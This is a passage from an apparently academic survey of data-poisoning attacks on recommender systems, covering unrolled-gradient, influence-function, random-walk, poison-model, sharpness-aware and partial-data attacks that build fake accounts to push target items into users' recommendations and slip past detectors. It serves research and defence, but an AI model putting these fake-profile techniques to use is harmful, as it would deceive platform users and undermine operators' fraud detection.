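The film from the previous section gives an example of this total. Its three honest users and one fake account all have a factor of 1, and $\lambda=1$. With a step size of 0.1, each step of gradient descent on half the training loss replaces the film's factor $q$ with $0.5q+0.1(1.5+x)$, where $x$ is the fake rating. A change in $x$ enters at every step with weight 0.1, and each later step halves its effect. The slope of $q$ with respect to $x$ is therefore $0.1+0.05+0.025+\dots$, which approaches 0.2, the value from the exact formula. If the fake account's own factor trains as well, unrolling includes the indirect effect that Li and colleagues' formula omits, and at a fake rating of 2 it approaches the true slope of 0.28.

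The drawback is that unrolling takes $O(Lm)$ memory for a model with $m$ parameters, because the attacker has to keep the parameters from every training step, while ordinary training keeps only the latest. Each update of the fake data also takes $O(Lm)$ extra time. One copy of the 3.3 million parameters in the earlier MovieLens example takes about 13 megabytes, so a hundred steps take 1.3 gigabytes. A model with a billion parameters would need 400 gigabytes for the same hundred steps.

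Truncated unrolling goes back through only the last $\tau$ steps, which reduces both requirements to $O(\tau m)$. In the film example, the last step alone gives half the slope and the last five give 97% of it. But with a step size of 0.01, the last five give only 23%, because most of the fake rating's effect builds up earlier.

Tang and colleagues tested how much the attack weakens when fewer training steps are unrolled, using synthetic data with 900 real users, 100 fake accounts and 300 items. The attacker knew everything about the recommender and trained it for 100 steps before each of 50 updates to the fake data. Unrolling all 100 steps raised the target's HR@10 to 0.568, while unrolling only the last five raised it to 0.368, about 65% as much. Ten items picked at random would give an HR@10 of 0.033. Recommendations for real users otherwise stayed about as accurate as before. However,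 one account in ten was fake, which is a large budget, and Tang and colleagues warn that the 65% may not hold for other data or models.

On real data with 1% fake accounts, the gains are much smaller. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* compares several attacks on 6,014 MovieLens users, counting a hit when any of five target items reaches a user's top 20. When the attacked model was of the same type as the surrogate, Li and colleagues' gradient ascent raised the hit ratio from 6.1% to 6.7%, and Tang and colleagues' attack raised it to 7.4%. With about 60 fake accounts, the better gradient roughly doubled the gain, from about 35 extra users to about 78. Results varied by a few tenths of a percentage point between runs, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

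The memory problem has since become much less serious. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that keeps only a few checkpoints and reruns short stretches of training to recover the states in between. For a run of 1,000 steps, this can mean storing around 30 states instead of 1,000, but it requires running the training about four times. The method gives exact gradients for models with billions of parameters.

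Engstrom and colleagues found that exact gradients through standard neural-network training were often infinite or unhelpful, because the trained model responds erratically to small changes in its data. They first had to smooth the training, for instance by widening the network and scaling down its final outputs. Their poisoned images then cut a classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, from 92% to 78%, whereas the best earlier attack had reduced it only to 91%. Someone attacking a recommender could smooth the training of a surrogate model in the same way, but could not change how the platform trains its own model.

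### A surrogate that takes clicks as input

Tang and colleagues also looked for a surrogate that needs no unrolling, and chose an item autoencoder. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress its input into a short code and reconstruct the input from that code. This one takes one item's whole column of clicks at a time, from both real users and fake accounts, and outputs a predicted score for each user and account.

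The network therefore computes real users' scores partly from fake clicks. The direct term is no longer zero, and the attacker can use it alone, with almost no extra memory or time. This attack was weaker than one that also unrolled much of the training, so the second term still mattered.

However, unrolling all 100 steps did not give the strongest attack on the autoencoder. Tang and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the attacker's problem has many local optima and that a slightly wrong gradient can help the search escape a poor one, much as the noise in stochastic gradient descent helps ordinary training. The comparison is loose, since truncation drops the same early steps every time instead of adding random noise. Engstrom and colleagues' results suggest another explanation, which is that when the attacker's objective is not smooth, the exact gradient at one point poorly predicts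 how the objective will change over a full step.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example had slightly more weight, without retraining. Suppose the model minimizes the average loss over $N$ ratings, and add a small extra weight $\zeta$ to the loss $\ell_{kj}$ on user $k$'s rating of item $j$. The best parameters then move at the rate

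$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\zeta}=-H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{kj}$$

where $H$ now holds the second derivatives of the average loss. Removing the rating amounts to setting $\zeta=-1/N$. The predicted rating of user $o$ for the target item $t$ therefore changes by about

$$\Delta\hat r_{ot}\approx\frac1N\,\big(\nabla_\theta\hat r_{ot}\big)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{kj}$$

From right to left, the factors describe how the rating pulls on the parameters, how far the parameters move as a result, and how that movement changes the prediction.

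Before any attack, the film in the earlier example has honest ratings of 1, 1 and $-0.5$, and its factor is 0.375 when the user factors are fixed at 1. According to the formula, removing the $-0.5$ would raise the factor by 0.22, and removing one of the 1s would lower it by 0.16. The $-0.5$ has the most influence because the model fits it worst. The true changes are 0.29 and 0.21, so the estimates are a quarter too small, because the film has so few ratings. With 200 ratings, they would be off by half a percent.

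Fang and colleagues use this estimate to decide which real users the attack should concentrate on. They measure the influence of one rating by summing the absolute changes in everyone's predicted rating of the target, and the influence of a user by summing over that user's ratings. The 400 users with the most influence form a set $S$. Fang and colleagues prove that picking users greedily achieves at least 63% of the best possible total. A stronger claim holds, because their total is a plain sum over users and taking the 400 highest scores is therefore optimal. The weakness of this sum is that it ignores how removing one user would change the influence of the others.

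They then craft one fake account at a time. With $w$ for the account's ratings and $\Gamma_u$ for user $u$'s current top ten, the account should minimize

$$\sum_{u\in S}\ \sum_{i\in\Gamma_u}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat r_{ui}-\hat r_{ut})/b}}+\eta\sum_i|w_i|$$

Because $b$ is only 0.01, each fraction is close to 1 if item $i$ outranks the target and close to 0 if the target outranks it. The double sum therefore roughly counts the items still ahead of the target. The last term keeps most of the account's ratings near zero.

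In Li and colleagues' pure push attack, the fillers had zero gradient. In Fang and colleagues' attack, some fillers have a nonzero gradient because a fake rating can push a competing item down. Items outside the 400 users' top-ten lists still have zero gradient, because Fang and colleagues use Li and colleagues' derivative of the item vector.

The table gives HR@10 when the attacker has 1% fake accounts, 20 filler items per account and full knowledge of the recommender. HR@10 was below 0.2% on both data sets before the attack.

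| Attack | Amazon music | Yelp | Amazon music, after detection | Yelp, after detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' gradient ascent | 18.0% | 41.6% | 3.1% | 11.4% |
| Fang and colleagues, 400 random users | 20.5% | 41.7% | 9.3% | 16.1% |
| Fang and colleagues, all users | 24.9% | 43.2% | 12.8% | 17.7% |
| Fang and colleagues, 400 influential users | 25.7% | 44.2% | 12.2% | 18.3% |

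Choosing users by influence gained at most one percentage point over using all users, and on the Amazon data it did slightly worse after detection. Most of the improvement over gradient ascent must therefore come from the new objective and the choice of fillers. Fang and colleagues also tried weighting all users by influence, which they recommend to attackers with enough computing power. This gave 45.0% on Yelp but only 24.4% on Amazon.

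The detector was a support vector machine, a standard classifier, and used six features, such as how far an account's ratings stray from each item's average. Fang and colleagues trained it on 800 real users and 800 fake users from the same attack it had to detect. Few operators would have such examples, but even with them the detector missed enough fake users to keep the target item in more than a tenth of users' recommendation lists. Later attacks use influence estimates as rewards in reinforcement learning.

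### Random walks on a graph of ratings

Some recommenders have no training run to differentiate. Fang, Yang and colleagues, in *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, attacked one of these in 2018, a type that eBay and Huawei's app store had used. It represents every user and item as a point and every rating as a line between them. To find items for Alice, it computes a random walk that starts at her point, follows lines with probabilities proportional to their ratings, and jumps back to her with probability $\alpha$ at each step. The long-run share of time spent at each point satisfies

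$$p_u=(1-\alpha)\,Q\,p_u+\alpha\,e_u$$

where $Q$ holds the probabilities of moving from one point to another and $e_u$ is 1 at user $u$ and 0 elsewhere. Alice's recommendations are the items she hasn't rated with the largest shares.

Suppose Alice has rated only item A, and nobody has rated the target. The walk can't reach the target, so the target's share is zero. If a fake account gives both items five stars, the target's share rises to 5.7% with $\alpha=0.3$. If the account also gives five stars to eight items that nobody else has rated, the share falls to 1.3%, because most steps out of the fake account now lead to those eight items. A filler helps only if real users have rated it, since the walk can then reach the fake account through it. In this model, even a one-star rating helps an item, though less than a five-star rating does.

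This may be why adding fillers had such different effects in the experiments. As the number of fillers rose from 10 to 50, the attack got weaker on MovieLens and, unevenly, stronger on Amazon's video store. Fang and colleagues left the pattern as an open question.

To optimize a fake account's ratings $w$, they differentiate the equation for the walk:

$$\frac{\partial p_u}{\partial w}=(1-\alpha)\left(\frac{\partial Q}{\partial w}\,p_u+Q\,\frac{\partial p_u}{\partial w}\right)$$

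This is a set of linear equations for the unknown slopes, which can be solved by repeated substitution. The walk has no fitted parameters, so the direct term is the whole gradient, and Tang and colleagues' criticism about a missing second term doesn't apply. The attack loss again counts the items ranked ahead of the target, over all users who haven't rated it.

On MovieLens 100K, adding 1% fake accounts with ten filler items each raised the HR@10 of a random target item from 0.22% to 0.69%, or from about two users to between six and seven. The hand-made attacks reached 0.30%. On the video data, which has 5,073 users, about 51 fake accounts raised a random target's HR@10 from 0.19% to 6.3%. For unpopular items in the same data, HR@10 rose from about 0.01% to 5.8%, an improvement of around 580 times.

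The optimized fillers did little better than random ones when the victim was a matrix-factorization recommender. On the video data with 1% fake accounts, HR@10 was 41.6% with optimized fillers and 41.4% with random ones.

Fang and colleagues trained a nearest-neighbour classifier on 150 real users and 150 fakes. When 3% of accounts were fake, it missed 46% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 5% of real users on MovieLens, compared with 34% and 7% on the video data. Removing every flagged account reduced HR@10 from 1.3% to 0.7% on MovieLens and from 18.3% to 10.3% on the video data. The classifier caught profiles optimized for influence less often than random ones on MovieLens, but slightly more often on the video data.

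### The poison model

Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, attacked neural matrix factorization. This recommender multiplies user and item vectors as before, feeds a second pair of vectors through several network layers, and combines the two results. Huang and colleagues judged the bi-level problem impractical here, since a single profile might need thousands of small changes, each followed by retraining. They build fake accounts from a "poison model" instead:

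1. Add an account whose only rating is a top score for the target, and train a copy of the recommender normally.
2. Keep training with an extra loss that raises the target's score for real users. The loss ignores a user once the target is safely ahead of the last item on that user's list.
3. Take the scores that this altered model predicts for the new account.
4. Multiply each score by the item's selection probability, which starts at 1, and make the 30 highest items the fillers.
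5. Multiply the selection probabilities of those items by a constant between 0.3 and 0.9, so that later accounts use different ones. Then start on the next account.

The method starts from the desired result. A recommender gives high scores to items that an account has already clicked. If the altered model gives certain items high scores for the fake account, an account that has clicked those items should fit that model well, and might push the real recommender towards it. This push isn't guaranteed, because the method never computes how the filler items affect the real recommender.

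The attack beat the alternatives in the white-box tests, but its hit ratios were low. On MovieLens 100K, 5% fake accounts raised a random target's HR@10 from 0.25% to 1.51%, against 0.90% for Li and colleagues' gradient ascent. For unpopular targets, it rose from zero to 2.06%, against 0.33%. On the larger MovieLens 1M, it rose from 0.17% to 0.99% for random targets, against 0.80% for the bandwagon attack. For random targets, 47 fake accounts therefore put the film in the top ten of about 12 more users on the first data set, and roughly 300 did so for about 50 more on the second.

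Fang and colleagues' 25.7% on Amazon music looks far more alarming, but both the victim recommenders and the data differ. An average item in that store has fewer than six ratings, so 88 fake ones far outnumber the real ones, while an average film in MovieLens 100K has about 59 ratings.

When the fake accounts didn't automatically rate the target, those built with Huang and colleagues' poison model still raised HR@10 from 0.25% to 0.64%, while the other attacks had almost no effect. The method also lost little effectiveness when the attacker saw only 30% of the ratings, reaching an HR@10 of 0.92% on MovieLens 1M.

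Their detector first uses a support vector machine to pick out suspicious accounts, then flags only those that gave a top rating to an item unusually popular within that group. It missed at most 6% of the fakes from the older attacks, but between 23% and 38% of those from the poison model. It also flagged about 13% of real users, which an operator might find hard to accept. After detection, the attack still reached 0.67% with 5% fake accounts, but only 0.29% with 1%, which was no better than the older attacks and barely above the 0.25% without any attack.

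### From fractions to clicks

Gradient methods produce fractional values, which the attacker has to turn into clicks or whole-star ratings. After every update, Tang and colleagues turn any value of at least 0.2 into a click and any lower value into no click. They suggest trying different thresholds to see which gives the strongest attack.

A threshold discards gradual progress. If an update raises an unclicked item's score to 0.15, the threshold resets it to zero, and the item never becomes a click unless its slope grows. Adding clicks is also easier than removing them, since a click appears after a rise of 0.2 but disappears only after a fall of more than 0.8. A threshold also doesn't limit how many items an account clicks. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* sets that limit by keeping a fixed number of the highest-scoring items in each profile, equal to the number an average real user has. This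 still discards the gaps between scores, because an item that barely makes the cut and one that easily does each become a single click.

Rounding also makes an exact gradient less useful, because the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change and the attacker makes a large one. For the fake account that rates only the film, the gradient at a rating of 0 is zero, yet a rating of 2 nearly doubles the film's factor.

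*Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Poisoning Attack on Sequential Recommendation* (2025) applies the bi-level formulation to recommenders that learn from sequences of clicks. The attacker's choice is even harder here, because the attacker has to choose the order of the items as well as the items themselves.

Both attacks by Fang and colleagues, and the one by Huang and colleagues, use the optimized values only to select the filler items. They then draw each filler's rating from a normal distribution around that item's average. In their paper on graph-based recommenders, Fang and colleagues explain that the optimized values are only approximate, and that ordinary ratings make a fake account similar to more real users.

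The finished profile is therefore Lam and Riedl's average attack with chosen fillers in place of random ones, and comparing the two attacks shows the effect of choosing the fillers. In the graph tests on Amazon's video data, choosing them raised HR@10 from 4.0% to 6.3% with 1% fake accounts, but only from 27.8% to 29.7% with 5%.

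## Attacking a recommender the attacker cannot see

An outside attacker who computes fake profiles against a surrogate has to enter them into a recommender that may work quite differently. The attacker relies on a hope that Zhang, Tian and colleagues stated in *Data Poisoning Attack against Recommender System Using Incomplete and Perturbed Data* (2021), that profiles that work against one model will also work against another if both recommend well on the same data.

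An attack computed against one recommender may also work against another, because any working recommender has to learn which items share an audience, and it learns this from the same clicks. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes profiles computed against a neighbourhood method that also promoted their targets in a factorization model and, less strongly, in a neural one. The paper attributes this to all three learning similar correlations from users' histories. For example, a fake account that clicks the target and ten horror films adds a link between them to the data, and any model trained on that data can learn it.

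A gradient-based attack exploits anything that lowers the attack loss on the surrogate, including features that other models lack. Suppose ten fake accounts click a target that nobody else has clicked, along with one filler item. A common item-based method measures similarity as the number of accounts that clicked both items divided by the number that clicked either. If 90 real users clicked the filler, the similarity is 10/100, or 0.1. If 990 did, it is 0.01, so the more popular filler reaches eleven times as many people but is only a tenth as similar to the target. A version of the method that keeps only the 50 most similar items for each item may drop such a weak link. Matrix factorization has no such cut-off, so an attack optimized on a matrix factorization surrogate doesn't account for it.

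### One surrogate, six victims

Tang and colleagues tested transferability on data from Gowalla, an app for checking in at places. The data cover 13,100 users and 14,000 venues, and the attacker could add 131 fake accounts, 1% of the number of real users. They trained each victim model from scratch on the real and fake data and counted a hit when any of five target venues appeared in a user's top 50 recommendations.

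The main surrogate was weighted regularized matrix factorization (WRMF), a form of matrix factorization for click data that penalizes errors on observed clicks more heavily than errors on blanks. The attack unrolled the last tenth of its training. The victims were WRMF itself, the item autoencoder from the previous section, neural matrix factorization, Mult-VAE, collaborative metric learning and an item-based neighbourhood method. Mult-VAE is an autoencoder that compresses each user's clicks instead of each item's. Collaborative metric learning scores an item by how close its vector lies to the user's. The neighbourhood method has no fitted vectors.

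In the table, popular venues are the top 5% by clicks, and rare venues are below the median. The number of extra users is the rise in HR@50 multiplied by 13,100.

| Victim | Popular, HR@50 before and after | Extra users | Rare, HR@50 before and after | Extra users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | 10.14% → 14.05% | 512 | 0.05% → 1.83% | 233 |
| Item autoencoder | 10.43% → 12.68% | 295 | 0.05% → 1.39% | 176 |
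| Neural factorization | 11.77% → 12.54% | 101 | 0.18% → 1.75% | 206 |
| Mult-VAE | 9.57% → 16.82% | 950 | 0.25% → 1.14% | 117 |
| Metric learning | 11.59% → 15.95% | 571 | 0.19% → 1.74% | 203 |
| Item-based | 14.98% → 25.54% | 1,383 | 0.69% → 1.94% | 164 |

The WRMF row does not test transfer, because the surrogate is the same type of model. For popular targets, the attack had a larger effect on three of the five models of other types than on WRMF. The largest gain was on the item-based method, which Tang and colleagues had included to test whether the attack would still work on a wholly different kind of recommender. Profiles from their other surrogates lost much of their effect on this method.

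How well the profiles transferred depended on the surrogate and the gradient in ways that are hard to predict. When Tang and colleagues fitted WRMF by alternating least squares and used only the direct term of the gradient, the profiles transferred much worse in most cases. With the item autoencoder as surrogate, however, unrolling more steps mostly did not help. The autoencoder's profiles did particularly well against Mult-VAE, perhaps because both models are autoencoders. Scoring by distance instead of by product made little difference. Tang and colleagues infer that the fake accounts move the target's vector towards those of real users, which both raises the product and shortens the distance.

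### Are rare items harder to promote?

Tang and colleagues conclude from their breakdown that rare items are much harder to promote. Measured by extra users, this holds for five of the six victim models. The exception is neural factorization, where rare venues gained about twice as many users as popular ones. Measured by relative increase, rare items are easier to promote. On WRMF, the hit ratio of rare venues rose 37-fold, from about 7 users to 240, while that of popular venues rose 1.4-fold.

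Popular venues are easier to promote because they are already just outside the top 50 for many people, so a small improvement in rank is enough. Tang and colleagues suggest that the vectors of rare items lie further from those of real users. This is compatible with the earlier calculation that an item with few ratings is easy to move, since its vector may still have a long way to go.

Zhang and colleagues' results on MovieLens 100K fit this reading. They divided the films into fifths by popularity and attacked WRMF with 28 fake accounts. Their stronger attack gained about 38 users for targets in the most popular fifth, 62 in the second, 34 in the third, 13 in the fourth and 4 in the last. The top fifth gained less than the second, but its targets already reached 57% of users before the attack, which left fewer people to win over.

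The comparison with bestsellers is irrelevant to the seller of an obscure product, for whom going from 7 viewers to 240 may well justify using 131 accounts.

### Computing profiles against a worse model

*Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (April 2026) makes transferability an optimization goal. It first tests Tang and colleagues' attack on MovieLens 1M, with WRMF as the surrogate. The attack raised HR@10 by 32% on WRMF, but only by 16% on BPR, 22% on LightGCN and 18% on SGL. BPR is matrix factorization trained to rank clicked items above unclicked ones. LightGCN repeatedly blends each user's vector with those of the items the user clicked, and each item's vector with those of the users who clicked it. SGL adds a second training task to LightGCN. The paper attributes the weaker results on these three models to the fake profiles overfitting the surrogate.

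Other results in the same paper show that overfitting cannot be the whole problem. On Gowalla, the same attack raised HR@20 by 13% on WRMF, the model its profiles were made for, but by 67% on LightGCN and 66% on SGL.

The proposed remedy, SharpAP, would ideally compute profiles against the worst possible victim: of all the models that fit the poisoned data well, the one on which the attack does least. Nobody can search through all such models, so SharpAP looks for a bad case close to the surrogate. This adds a third level to the bi-level problem:

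$$\min_{X'}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ L_{\text{attack}}(\theta^*+\delta)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \big[L_{\text{train}}(X,\theta)+L_{\text{train}}(X',\theta)\big]$$

The inner minimization trains the surrogate as before. The maximization then shifts its parameters by a vector $\delta$ of length at most $\epsilon$, in whichever way hurts the attack most. The outer minimization looks for fake data $X'$ that succeed even after this shift. Over such a short distance the attack loss is nearly a straight line, so the worst shift has a simple approximation: a step of length $\epsilon$ along the slope $g$ of the attack loss, or $\delta=\epsilon\,g/\|g\|$. The algorithm is then:

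1. Train the surrogate on the real data and the current fake profiles.
2. Compute $g$, the slope of the attack loss with respect to the trained parameters.
3. Shift the parameters by $\delta$, which makes the attack slightly less successful.
4. At the shifted parameters, compute the slope of the attack loss with respect to every fake click.
5. Update the fake profiles, keep the allowed number of top-scoring items in each, and return to step 1.

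For example, suppose one set of profiles gives an attack loss of 1.0 on the surrogate, with a gradient of length 20, and another gives 1.2, with a gradient of length 4. An ordinary attack selects the first because its loss is lower. With $\epsilon=0.05$, the worst nearby losses are about $1.0+0.05\times20=2.0$ and $1.2+0.05\times4=1.4$, so SharpAP selects the second. The technique comes from sharpness-aware minimization, which trains neural networks to reach a loss that stays low when the parameters change a little.

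SharpAP requires little extra computation. Each update needs one more backward pass through the model, and on MovieLens 1M the running time of Tang and colleagues' attack rose from 465 to 483 seconds on one graphics processor. SharpAP can also be added to other gradient attacks, and the paper adds it to five of them.

The next table gives HR@20 for the same 6,014 MovieLens users and 60 fake accounts as in the previous section. SimGCL is another model related to LightGCN. The last column gives the gains over no attack as numbers of users, first without SharpAP and then with it.

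| Victim | No attack | Tang and colleagues' attack | The same with SharpAP | Extra users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | 6.14% | 7.43% | 7.83% | 78, 102 |
| BPR | 2.94% | 3.33% | 4.34% | 23, 84 |
| LightGCN | 4.17% | 4.91% | 6.42% | 45, 135 |
| SGL | 1.71% | 1.96% | 2.29% | 15, 35 |
| SimGCL | 1.52% | 2.03% | 2.34% | 31, 49 |

SharpAP at least tripled the number of users gained on BPR and LightGCN, but its improvement on WRMF is about as large as the variation between runs. The paper's headline improvements, 48% for BPR and 27% for WRMF, are relative to no attack. Relative to Tang and colleagues' attack, the improvements are 30% and 5%.

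SharpAP also helped attacks aimed at one group of users. When the attack is aimed at women, its loss rewards high scores among women and penalizes high scores among men, and success is measured by the gap between the two groups' hit ratios. For unpopular films on WRMF, Tang and colleagues' attack widened the gap in HR@10 from 0.02 to 0.14 percentage points, and SharpAP widened it to 1.05 percentage points.

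The gains nearly disappear on a larger catalogue. The Amazon book data have 52,643 users and 91,599 items, so a 1% attack takes 526 fake accounts. On LightGCN, these accounts raised the number of users who saw a target item in their top 20 from about 83 to 90 without SharpAP and to 99 with it, so even with SharpAP the attacker needed about 33 fake accounts for each real user gained.

### Can a nearby model stand in for a different one?

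*Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* backs the method with a bound. If the victim's parameters $\theta^v$ lie within $\epsilon$ of the surrogate's, and the slope of the attack loss changes no faster than a constant $M$ allows, then

$$L_{\text{attack}}(\theta^v)\le L_{\text{attack}}(\theta^*)+\epsilon\,\|g\|+\tfrac12 M\epsilon^2$$

SharpAP in effect minimizes the first two terms on the right, so it would limit the loss on any such victim. The mathematics is sound, but the assumption about distance is not plausible. The paper defends it by arguing that most recommenders place users and items in a shared vector space, so training on the same data should lead them to similar places.

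In the experiments, $\epsilon$ limits the total distance across all parameters to 0.05. This version of MovieLens 1M has a total of 9,246 users and items. With 64 numbers per vector, the model has about 592,000 parameters, so the limit allows them to differ by less than 0.0001 on average. Even two training runs of the same model from different random starts are unlikely to produce parameters that close.

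Two models can give the same recommendations even if their parameters differ. Reversing the sign of the first number in every user and item vector leaves every dot product between them unchanged. If those numbers are around 0.1 in size, the reversal moves the parameters by about 19, nearly 400 times the permitted distance. If the models have different architectures, the distance can be impossible to measure. An autoencoder has network weights where WRMF has user vectors, and an item-based method has no vectors. All five victims in the paper have a vector for every user and item, so the paper doesn't test those cases.

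The argument also has a gap where it replaces the worst possible victim with the worst model within a tiny radius. Profiles that succeed against the worst possible victim must do at least as well on average. But the worst model within the radius may be far easier to attack than the worst one overall, so success against it guarantees nothing about models outside the radius.

The method may help by making the target items harder to promote on the surrogate. In factorization, every real user contributes to the gradient for a target item's vector, while only one user contributes to the gradient for that user's own vector. Most of the shift therefore probably falls on the target items and moves them away from real users. An attack trained under these harder conditions would have a safety margin, which could help against many victims even if none of them is close to the surrogate.

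A second set of tests, with LightGCN as the surrogate, fits this explanation better than the official one. Without SharpAP, Tang and colleagues' attack worked better when the surrogate matched the victim. Its HR@20 on LightGCN was 5.32% with LightGCN as the surrogate and 4.91% with WRMF. With SharpAP, WRMF was the better surrogate, at 6.42% against 6.08%. It was also better for the other four attacks with SharpAP, whether or not it had been without it, so knowing the victim's architecture was no longer an advantage. The tests may contain a copying error, because the results of Tang and colleagues' attack with SharpAP on WRMF and BPR are identical to the last digit under both surrogates, while the corresponding results for the other four attacks differ.

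A real attacker would also have difficulty choosing the radius, because they cannot see the victim to compare how well different values work on it. The paper compares five values using LightGCN as the victim. Smaller values turn SharpAP back into the ordinary attack, and larger ones weaken it because the shifted model no longer resembles a working recommender.

The choice of surrogate may matter more for some attacks than for others. *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles* (2022) reports that replacing WRMF with either of two other surrogates usually changed the results little. An attacker can prepare for unknown architectures more directly by using several models at once. *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (2020) does this by combining the rankings of different models in a weighted vote.

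### Working from partial and falsified data

In the experiments so far, the attacker has all the real data. A platform may publish only some of it, or add false records to protect its users' privacy. Zhang and colleagues simulated both with a data set that was 90% real clicks and 10% invented ones. They designed two attacks for it, both using WRMF as the surrogate.

The first, RAPU-G, solves the usual bi-level problem but gives less weight to records that look false. It estimates for each user and each item what share of their records survived and what share is genuine. If $\gamma$ is the estimated genuine share for a given user and item, the probability that a recorded click between them is real is

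$$\frac{\gamma\,N(1;\hat r,\sigma^2)}{\gamma\,N(1;\hat r,\sigma^2)+(1-\gamma)\,N(1;\bar r,\sigma^2)}$$

Here $N(1;\hat r,\sigma^2)$ is the height at 1 of a normal curve centred on the surrogate's prediction $\hat r$, and $\bar r$ is the average entry in the data. Zhang and colleagues set $\sigma=0.3$ and start $\gamma$ at 0.8. With these settings and $\bar r=0.06$, the share of MovieLens 100K that is filled in, a click that the surrogate predicted at 0.8 has a 99.8% chance of being real, and one it predicted at 0 has a 67% chance. The method treats blanks similarly, since some of them hide real clicks. It alternates between estimating these probabilities and updating the shares. One drawback is that it also discounts real people with unusual tastes.

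The second attack, RAPU-R, skips the repeated retraining and works backwards from the goal:

1. Find the direction in which the target's vector should move, which is towards the vectors of the users the attacker wants to reach.
2. Find the vector a fake account would need for its click on the target to pull in that direction.
3. Choose fillers that would give the account this vector, searching only the most popular 10% of items.

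Popular items have enough records left after deletions for the surrogate to estimate their vectors well. RAPU-R ran more than ten times as fast as Tang and colleagues' attack, labelled "unrolled gradient" below. The figures are HR@50 for any of five targets with 1% fake accounts, on MovieLens 100K and data from Amazon's video store.

| Attack | MovieLens, WRMF | MovieLens, LightGCN | Video, WRMF | Video, LightGCN |
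|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4% | 6.8% | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| Random fillers | 6.0% | 7.3% | 7.1% | 6.7% |
| Unrolled gradient | 7.2% | 7.8% | 9.1% | 15.4% |
| RAPU-G | 7.8% | 8.6% | 10.9% | 18.1% |
| RAPU-R | 8.4% | 7.9% | 10.5% | 13.3% |

On the video data, the optimized profiles again did more damage to LightGCN than to a victim of the surrogate's own type. Random fillers already achieved most of the gain on WRMF in this data, where the average user has only seven interactions. RAPU-G came first in 21 of the 24 combinations of data, victim and budget. RAPU-R beat the unrolled gradient in nine of the twelve comparisons with at most 1% fake accounts, but in only two of the twelve with 3% or 5%. Choosing the same few useful items for every fake account seems to help only when there are few accounts.

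When Zhang and colleagues raised the share of invented records to 20%, the unrolled gradient did about as well against WRMF as the simpler attacks, while RAPU-G kept a clear lead. They did not isolate the reason. Besides treating invented records differently, RAPU-G uses a different attack loss and favours popular fillers, and either could explain part of the lead. In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, RAPU-G and the unrolled gradient performed about equally well on the complete data, which suggests that the treatment of invented records does contribute.

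An attacker who holds 90% of a platform's clicks still knows a great deal, and *Practical Cross-System Shilling Attacks with Limited Access to Data* (2023) criticizes the method for needing so much data. In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave their attacker data on half the users and far fewer fake accounts. Their method promotes the target through a second item, the trigger, that is easier to promote. To choose the trigger, it runs one round of optimization for each candidate and picks the item whose attack loss falls most. Every fake profile then contains both items, and the attack loss gives equal weight to promoting each. Models that learn which items go together should then promote the target along with the trigger.

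On Amazon book data, ten fake accounts raised HR@20 from zero to 1.14% on WRMF and to 0.76% on both the item autoencoder and Mult-VAE. The attack aimed to reach a cluster of users with similar tastes. The percentages match a cluster of 1,050 users, so 1.14% would be 12 users. Tang and colleagues' attack reached no users on WRMF or the item autoencoder and one on Mult-VAE.

The trigger method's advantage is less certain for a random third of users. With ten accounts, one set of tests on WRMF gave 0.40% for the trigger method and zero for Tang and colleagues' attack, while another set gave 0.74% and 0.31%, respectively. With five accounts, the second set gave 0.19% and 0.15%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

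Mao and colleagues warn that profiles may transfer less well if the attacker's data come from an unrelated platform, a case they did not test. An attacker without a suitable data set might build the surrogate from data sampled on the site itself, as Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2021) did in *Reverse Attack*.

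## Generating fake profiles that resemble real users

The attacks described so far optimize a fake profile's effect on the recommender, and their loss functions don't reward resemblance to real profiles. Li and colleagues' sampler came closest to producing realistic profiles, but they lack the relationships between ratings that come from a person's taste. A generative adversarial network (GAN) can learn these relationships from examples. Researchers borrowed GANs from image generation and had to adapt them to ratings.

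### Two networks in competition

A GAN's generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into a fake profile, and the discriminator $D$ estimates the probability that a profile is real. Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, compares them to a counterfeiter and the police. They pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

$$\min_G\max_D\ \ \mathbb E_{x\ \text{real}}\big[\log D(x)\big]+\mathbb E_{z}\big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\big]$$

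The symbol $\mathbb E$ stands for an average. Training alternates between the two networks:

1. Draw a batch of real profiles and generate a batch of fake ones.
2. Adjust the discriminator to give the real profiles higher probabilities and the fakes lower ones.
3. Generate new fakes, hold the discriminator fixed, and adjust the generator so that its fakes get higher probabilities.
4. Return to step 1.

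For a given generator, the best discriminator returns $p_{\text{real}}/(p_{\text{real}}+p_{\text{fake}})$, where $p_{\text{real}}$ and $p_{\text{fake}}$ are how common a profile is among real users and among fakes. It returns 0.75 for a profile three times as common among real users as among fakes, and step 3 makes the generator produce more profiles like it. If training fully succeeds, every profile is equally common in both groups and the discriminator always returns 1/2.

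In practice, the generator usually maximizes $\log D(G(z))$ in step 3 instead of minimizing $\log(1-D(G(z)))$. Both objectives favor fakes that the discriminator rates as likely to be real, but when it gives a fake only a 1% chance of being real, the gradient of the first is about a hundred times as large. The generator can therefore still learn when the discriminator easily detects its fakes.

### Why ratings are harder than pictures

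The average MovieLens 100K profile is 94% blank, unlike a photograph, in which every pixel has a value. The pattern of blanks is informative. For example, someone who has rated six obscure Westerns probably likes Westerns, whatever scores they gave.

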